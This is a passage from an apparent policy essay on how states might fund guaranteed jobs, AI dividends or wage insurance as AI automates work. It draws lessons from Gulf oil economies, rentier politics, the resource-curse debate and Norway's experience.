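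A country without large AI companies could tax sales to its own residents in the same way. If a country of 50 million people spent $1 billion a year on foreign AI services, a 3% tax would raise $30 million, enough for 6,000 guaranteed jobs at $5,000 each. Taxing the AI companies' profits or their shareholders would raise more, but the country could not easily do either.

Sales taxes on AI also fail to raise money for some of the workers most at risk. If an American airline replaces a call center in the Philippines with AI, Filipino workers lose their jobs, but the airline buys the AI service in the United States. The Philippine government loses the tax on the workers' wages and can't tax the sale. A national AI tax can help these workers only if the countries that collect it agree to share the money.

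Smaller countries may also find it hard to tax American technology companies. Canada dropped its digital services tax in June 2025, days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reported that governments had yet to agree on what an AI tax should cover.

### Jobs, dividends or wage insurance?

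A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on companies with more than $200 million of revenue from AI, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. The shares would go into a public fund that pays Americans a dividend. Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is around $1,000 for each American.

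The same $350 billion would pay for about 5.4 million guaranteed jobs, far more than Casar's tax could support today. But the money depends on share prices, and Asma Derja raised the same objection to AI dividends in the Gulf. The $350 billion estimate implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion. Congress has never used its taxing power to take part ownership of a company, so the courts would probably have to decide whether it can.

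Casar called a small basic income for everyone "dystopic" and said that Americans want to contribute. Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, makes a fuller case for putting work first. In *Economic Dignity* (2020), he argues that policy should enable people to care for their families, pursue their potential and sense of purpose, and take part in the economy without being dominated or humiliated. A generous dividend would help people care for their families and make it easier to leave a bad employer, but it would not give anyone a purpose. Sperling favors creating more of what he calls "double-dignity" jobs, such as caring for older people, which can give dignity to both the worker and the person receiving help. Full employment also helps people who already have jobs, because employers who cannot easily replace them have to treat them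 better.

The best argument for dividends is that they reach everyone. Under a job guarantee, a parent at home with a disabled child would have to take a job on top of caregiving to get any money. Dividends also don't require anyone to prove that AI caused a layoff, or cities to invent work. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, has proposed an "AI Dividend" that would begin only once AI had displaced a meaningful amount of labor, according to Blockchain.News' *NY Lawmaker Proposes AI Dividend Tax to Fund Direct Payments to Americans*. That would avoid paying everyone before there was a need, but somebody would have to decide when AI had displaced enough labor to start.

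Whether a job guarantee or a dividend costs less depends on how many people lose their jobs. A dividend of $1,000 a year is far too small to replace a salary. Paying $15,000 to each of roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $4 trillion a year, as much as 62 million guaranteed jobs at $65,000 each. A job guarantee pays only those who take a job, so it costs less as long as fewer than about a third of workers need it. Beyond that point the dividend costs less, but it gives each person without work a much lower income.

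Wage insurance would suit people who can find another job only at lower pay. The government pays part of the difference between their old and new wages for a limited time. If someone loses an $80,000 job and takes one at $50,000, a program that covered half the loss would pay $15,000 a year, less than a quarter of the cost of a guaranteed job. The United States once offered this to some workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Hyman, Kovak and Leive, in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), compared people on either side of the age cutoff and found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. The program closed to newly displaced workers in 2022.

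The older workers in that program were looking for jobs in an economy that still had plenty of them. Wage insurance pays nothing to people who find no job, so they would have to rely on unemployment benefits. Blake reported that Wyden's bill would let those benefits last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%. That is twice the usual maximum and would help greatly in a recession, but someone whose occupation had disappeared might still be looking for work when the payments stopped.

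## Which oil-state lessons hold when machines replace workers?

When someone holds a make-work job, the economy loses what that person would have produced elsewhere. This loss, called an opportunity cost, falls as machines get better and cheaper. Suppose AI software that costs $500 a year to run can keep a firm's accounts as well as a person can. Firms would then have little reason to pay a person more than $500 a year for the same work. If the state gives an accountant a make-work job, the country loses at most $500 worth of bookkeeping a year.

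### Make-work does most harm when automation is partial

Imagine a country with a million workers, each of whom produced $40,000 a year before automation. The state gives a make-work job to everyone whose job a machine takes. Suppose the chance that such a person could have found other useful work equals the share of jobs that people still do. If *a* is the share of jobs that machines have taken, then:

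lost output = 1,000,000 × a × (1 − a) × $40,000

| Share of jobs automated | People in make-work | Share who could have found useful work | Output lost per post | Total output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 90% | $36,000 | $3.6 billion |
| 50% | 500,000 | 50% | $20,000 | $10 billion |
| 99% | 990,000 | 1% | $400 | $0.4 billion |

As automation spreads, more people hold make-work posts, but a smaller share of them could have done useful work elsewhere. When 10% of jobs are automated, few people are in make-work. At 99%, almost none of the people in make-work could have found anything useful to do. At 50%, half a million people are in make-work, and half of them could have been doing useful work. The loss peaks at exactly 50% only because of the assumption about how many people could find other work. If people could easily learn new jobs, it would peak at a higher level of automation.

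The table probably understates the harm at 50% automation, because it assumes everyone whose job survives stays in it. The surviving jobs would be the ones machines cannot do, perhaps nursing or repairing power lines. If the guaranteed job paid better, as in the Gulf, some nurses and electricians would leave for it. Losing 50,000 of them would cost another $2 billion a year at $40,000 each, and more if automated factories stood idle waiting for repairs. The Gulf's experience, where public pay drew citizens away from private work, is therefore most relevant to a half-automated economy.

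At 99%, the loss is small only if machines are both capable and plentiful. If chips or electricity were scarce, people could still usefully do simple jobs and free the machines for harder ones. Make-work could also slow the machines down. An idle official does little economic harm, but requiring officials to sign permits that software has already checked delays applicants.

Even under full automation, a make-work job would take up the employee's time. In *The Wages of Oil* (2014), the political scientist Michael Herb cites a 2006 estimate by the UAE's economy minister that government staff worked about 180 days a year and private employees 275. Those 180 days would be time away from children, friends or anything else the employee preferred to do. Once nobody needs the work, this lost time becomes the main drawback of make-work, which strengthens the case for short hours or for giving people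 cash instead of jobs.

### The Dubai strategy

Gulf economies already run largely on foreign labor. *The Political Realities of Economic Reform in the Gulf Monarchies* (Herb 2017) describes a "Dubai strategy" for when oil no longer pays for everything. The state lets employers bring in plenty of cheap foreign workers, taxes the economy they build, and passes the revenue to citizens through public jobs. A public job guarantee in an automated economy would work the same way, with machines in place of the foreign workers.

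The strategy depends on the number of foreigners per citizen. Herb estimated that the UAE had about eight. If each foreigner produced $25,000 a year and the state collected a tenth of it, the tax would raise $20,000 per citizen. If a quarter of citizens held public jobs, roughly the Kuwaiti share, that would pay each public employee $80,000. Saudi Arabia has only about 0.7 foreigners per citizen, so the same tax would pay each public employee $7,000. Herb doubts that Saudi Arabia, Oman or Bahrain, which have less oil wealth per person, could copy Dubai. An automated economy would not face the same limit, since it could install as many machines per citizen as it could afford and power.

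The UAE has not yet replaced oil with taxes on a foreign-run economy. Value-added and excise taxes raised about 41 billion dirhams in 2024, according to the UAE Ministry of Finance's *Ministry of Finance Reports Over AED 46 Billion in Distributed Tax Revenues* (2026). That was a third of the 124.5 billion the country's governments spent on pay, as reported by EnterpriseAM. Fees and company taxes bring in more, but the IMF estimates that without oil revenue and investment income, the 2024 deficit before interest would have been about 17% of non-oil GDP. Dubai is closer to replacing oil. In its 2019 budget, it expected 8% of revenue to come from oil, 25% from taxes and 64% from other income, according to Gulf News' *8% of Dubai government income to come from oil* (2019). But Dubai also benefits from a federal government that Abu Dhabi's oil helps to fund.

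### How machines differ from migrants

Herb objects to the Dubai strategy mainly on political grounds, because it makes citizens a small, privileged minority in their own country, living on taxes from millions of residents who have no vote. Those residents have rights and needs, and their children may never have lived anywhere else. Machines would remove much of this problem, because they have no families to house and no claim to citizenship.

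Migrants have also absorbed losses that might otherwise have reached citizens. When oil prices fell in the mid-2010s, Herb writes, the Saudi government stopped paying some contractors, who then stopped paying their foreign workers. An automated state would have no such group to absorb losses, so cuts would reach citizens' salaries sooner. Switching machines off in a bad year would save little beyond the electricity, because the state would already have paid for the machines.

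Money can leave a country whether migrants or machines do the work. According to the IMF, migrants and other private residents transferred about $57 billion more out of the UAE in 2024 than came in, or a tenth of GDP. A country that uses foreign AI pays license fees and profits to the AI's owners. But migrants also spend part of their wages locally, on rent and groceries, and pay value-added tax. If machines replaced them, Dubai would lose that spending and tax revenue.

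Gulf governments still have good reason to welcome the replacement of workers by machines. In the World Economic Forum essay, Mahroum argued that automation appealed to them because the desert could not support much more population growth. A Baker Institute paper (2026) predicts that AI's effects will be more clearly positive in the region than in most other places. Hertog, in *The future of migrant work in the GCC*, cites a McKinsey estimate that over 93% of the labor that automation could save in the UAE is in jobs held by foreigners. Those workers rarely have the unions or political influence to resist.

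Cheap migrant labor has also delayed automation. Hertog notes that wages made up only 32% of the UAE's private non-oil output in 2012, while they typically make up 60% or more of GDP elsewhere. Machines would have to become very cheap to replace the worst-paid migrants, so laborers in the Gulf may keep their jobs longer than office staff in richer countries.

Herb considered what would happen if a Gulf state had to manage without migrants. The economy would shrink sharply and services would become much more expensive. The main benefit would be that employers would have to raise wages until citizens took the jobs, so citizens would finally do productive private work. If machines replaced the migrants instead, services could stay cheap and the economy need not shrink, but employers would have no reason to raise wages to draw citizens into private work.

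### AI can do the ministries' work too

Migrants took over most private-sector jobs in the Gulf, but citizens kept the ministry jobs. AI threatens that division because many ministry jobs consist of checking forms, drafting letters and keeping records. *Artificial intelligence and the Gulf Cooperation Council workforce* (Albous, Stephens and Al-Jayyousi, 2025) reports that clerical and mid-level administrative jobs face a heightened risk of automation.

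The UAE is already trying to automate this work. In April 2026 it set a two-year goal of moving half of its government sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, software that can carry out a series of tasks without a person directing each one. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* reports that the government will judge ministers partly on how quickly they adopt it. By late November it had enlisted nine technology companies to help train more than 80,000 federal employees (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*).

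Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister in charge of the project, has said that agentic AI "does not replace people", according to TradeArabia's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. His ministry plans to convert 75% of its operations, services and specialized functions to agentic AI.

If governments automate the work but keep the staff, they turn useful jobs into make-work, even without announcing a policy to do so. The invented ministry from earlier has 10,000 staff and needs 6,000. If AI takes over half of the necessary work, the ministry needs only 3,000, and its surplus rises from 4,000 to 7,000 without any new hires.

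A Gulf government that wanted to cut staff would probably start with foreigners. Herb calls them a prime target for public-sector budget cuts and cites Abu Dhabi's state oil company, which had laid off 5,000 workers. AI could therefore replace foreign clerks while citizens in similar posts kept their jobs, but only until few foreigners remained. Most other countries have few foreign civil servants to dismiss first.

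### Oil rents and AI profits

The Gulf states own their oil while it is still in the ground, so most of the rent goes directly to the treasury. AI profits go first to companies, and a government gets only what it can tax or what it earns from shares, which is why Jad Haddad told Fast Company Middle East that the bigger question in the Gulf is who owns the AI economy.

Companies can also move AI profits across borders, which they can't do with an oil field. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI belongs to a foreign multinational. The country can tax robots where they work, but the multinational charges its local business a license fee for the AI and records the profit abroad. In the long run, ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing from that profit, and the location of the servers makes little difference. A levy on digital services raises much more,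 at 3.7% of output.

Even that is a small sum by Gulf standards. Kuwait's oil revenue in 2024/25 was about 40% of GDP, and 3.7% of GDP would cover less than a fifth of its budgeted salaries. The simulation's figures depend on its assumptions, and a country where the AI companies are based would collect more. But only a few countries are in that position, and most of the rest would need to fund a guarantee with revenue closer to 3.7% of GDP than to 40%.

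Oil producers also had to share their rent with foreign companies until governments forced better terms and, mostly in the 1970s, took over the industry. That solution would be hard to repeat with AI. Governments that seized oil fields got the oil itself, but seizing a foreign AI company's local office may yield only some servers and a model that newer ones soon overtake.

Competition could also eliminate AI rent. An oil field with low production costs earns rent because few others are like it, while an AI company earns rent only as long as rivals cannot offer something as good. If many companies could, prices would fall toward the cost of chips and electricity. Everyone would have cheaper goods, but the state would have less AI profit to tax to pay the salaries of people without other income. It might do better to tax land and energy, which Drago and Laine expect to stay valuable.

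Oil revenue rises and falls with the oil price. The average price of the UAE's oil exports fell from $82 a barrel in 2023 to about $70 in 2025, and in December 2025 the IMF projected $66 for 2026, but then the war drove prices up. An IMF mission in July still expected the UAE to run budget and trade surpluses, according to TradeArabia's *UAE economy shows remarkable resilience to conflict says IMF* (2026). AI revenue might be steadier because it doesn't depend on a strait staying open to shipping. But AI companies have not been through a long slump, so nobody knows how far their profits would fall in one.

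Oil also runs out. In *Resource Curse Revisited*, Stevens, Lahn and Kooroshy (2015) argue that a country selling oil is exchanging underground wealth for cash rather than earning income. If it spends the cash on salaries, it ends the year poorer. The owner of an AI service has to replace worn-out chips, but can keep selling the same answer without using up a reserve. A state could therefore spend a much larger share of AI revenue than of oil revenue each year without leaving future citizens worse off.

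Growth in AI revenue would help even more. The invented oil exporter ran out of rent for wages in its twenty-first year because its payroll grew by 5% a year while its rent stayed flat. If AI revenue also grew by 5% a year, wages would take a constant share of it. But *The Wages of Oil* observes that the richest Gulf states set public pay according to their oil income rather than productivity. Public employees in an automated economy would probably also expect raises when AI revenue grew, and those raises would be hard to reverse if revenue later fell.

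### The intelligence curse

A government that can afford a job guarantee may still choose not to fund one. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine argue that powerful institutions look after ordinary people because people make money for them, as taxpayers or workers, and can affect their hold on power, by voting or revolting. A state that relies on wage taxes gains from building schools, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax, but a state that relies on AI revenue would not have this incentive.

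Drago and Laine think teachers could lose their jobs even if most parents still wanted a human to teach their children, because the state would have no incentive to fund schools. They expect the problem to be worse with AI than with oil. Oil states still need people to run ministries and armies, and their oil will run out one day, which gives them a reason to develop other industries. Neither would be true of a state with fully capable AI. Competition between countries would also discourage governments from supporting their people, since a country that taxed its AI companies to do so could fall behind one that did not.

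Oil states have behaved very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014 both countries had resource rents of slightly over $8,000 per person, and both had kept the same authoritarian ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of token taxes, is therefore wrong to include Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

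Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats that rulers faced. Sultan Qaboos came to power during an armed rebellion in southern Oman and urgently needed to win people over. Drago and Laine accept this explanation but are not reassured by it. A ruler who shares wealth out of fear can return to repression when the fear passes, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make a revolt almost impossible. The drones are more worrying for a job guarantee, because Gulf rulers hired many soldiers and police partly to have loyal people protecting them. Machines that could do this would remove one of the strongest reasons for the payroll.

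The predicted return to repression is less well supported. Kuwait, Qatar and the UAE have provided free health care, free education through university, and housing grants or interest-free loans for decades, long after any serious threat of revolution had passed. Drago and Laine could reply that rulers in these countries still fear unrest, as the rush to create jobs in 2011 suggests.

A stronger objection is that Gulf states reward people for being citizens, not for being economically useful. Migrants do most of the private-sector work but receive the least from the state, and citizens receive the most even though the economy could often do without their work. Employers can replace migrants with others from abroad, so being useful gives migrants little bargaining power. Citizens have a claim on the state because they belong to the country and because rulers need them to consent, or at least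 not to protest. That claim has lasted two generations with little connection to productivity, so while it could weaken, losing useful work would not be enough to end it.

Norway is the usual counterexample. Drago and Laine, who discuss it at length, credit its success to the institutions it had before the oil. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Drago and Laine's warning sign that the intelligence curse is taking hold is a rise in that share towards oil's share of revenue in Norway, about 30%, or Saudi Arabia, 75%. But Norway looks after its people very well at 30%, so passing that level would be weak evidence of the curse. Saudi Arabia's share had fallen to about 54% in 2025, according to the IMF projections used earlier.

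Norway offers only limited reassurance, because its government has always depended on its workers. Taxes on the non-oil economy still supply most of its revenue. The National's *Myths and truths of the resource curse* notes that Norway also expects people to work, and reserves social assistance mainly for those who are willing to work but can't find a job, or who are poor for reasons beyond their control. Norway shows that a country with large rents can keep investing in its citizens, but not what would happen if the rents were all it had.

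### Doubts about the resource curse

Drago and Laine's argument builds on the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in natural resources do worse than others. Economists disagree about whether it exists. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, writes that such countries grew more slowly on average over four decades, but finds the variation among them more interesting, since Botswana and Norway prospered while Nigeria and Venezuela did not. *Is the Resource Curse a Myth?*, on the Global Anticorruption Blog, discusses work by Michael Alexeev and Robert Conrad, who instead found that resource wealth was associated with higher growth and had no consistent effect on the quality of institutions.

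Researchers may disagree partly because they start measuring at different points. Suppose oil raises a country's income per person from $10,000 to $30,000, and growth then slows to 1% a year. A neighbor without oil starts at $10,000 and grows by 2% a year. After forty years, the neighbor has about $22,000 per person and the oil country almost $45,000. A study that measured growth only after the initial rise would find that the oil country grew more slowly, which could be taken as evidence of a curse even though the country is twice as rich. Stevens and his co-authors consider the Gulf more prosperous than it would have been without oil but still highly vulnerable.

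These doubts weaken the claim that AI wealth would make a country poorer, but few people who worry about AI revenue expect that. Drago and Laine worry about who would get the money, which average income doesn't show. Equatorial Guinea, for example, looks like a middle-income country when judged by average income.

### Would older democracies follow the Gulf?

An established democracy would enter this transition with advantages that the Gulf monarchies lacked. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. The Cato Institute's *Curse or Blessing?* points out that Australia, Canada and Chile have large natural resources and have avoided the worst outcomes. It credits their economic freedom, though that is hard to separate from their elected governments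 and functioning courts.

Voters can have political influence without working. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, and politicians are very reluctant to cut their benefits. If automation put most adults out of work, they would still outnumber the owners of AI companies at every election. Established tax systems would also help, because these countries already have tax inspectors, company accounts and courts that can enforce a tax bill. The Gulf states had to build much of this after they became rich.

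Businesses could also lose influence over voters. Herb argues that employing few citizens and paying little tax weakens Gulf firms politically and can put them in sharp conflict with the citizen middle class. AI companies in a heavily automated democracy could be in the same position. A politician who threatened a car factory might lose its workers' votes, but a data center employs few people. Voters might then support very high taxes on AI, and the companies' best defense would be a threat to move elsewhere.

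But elections would not prevent the Gulf's budget problems. Kuwait's elected parliament obstructed cuts to welfare and public pay, as one would expect when most working citizens worked for the government. If a democracy put half its voters in guaranteed jobs, every party might promise them a raise. That seems a more likely failure for an old democracy than the neglect seen in Equatorial Guinea, at least while elections remain free.

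It is harder to judge from oil states whether elections would remain free. Norwegians kept their jobs, their unions and their importance as taxpayers throughout the oil boom. Workers in an automated democracy would lose the power to strike and much of their importance as taxpayers, and would have to rely on votes and courts alone. *Position* argues that governments should pass AI taxes while they still depend on workers and have a reason to. That advice is sensible even though the paper is wrong about Oman. Norway took more than thirty years after finding oil to adopt its spending rule. A country that lost most of its wage-tax revenue in ten years would have much less time to agree on who should get the money.
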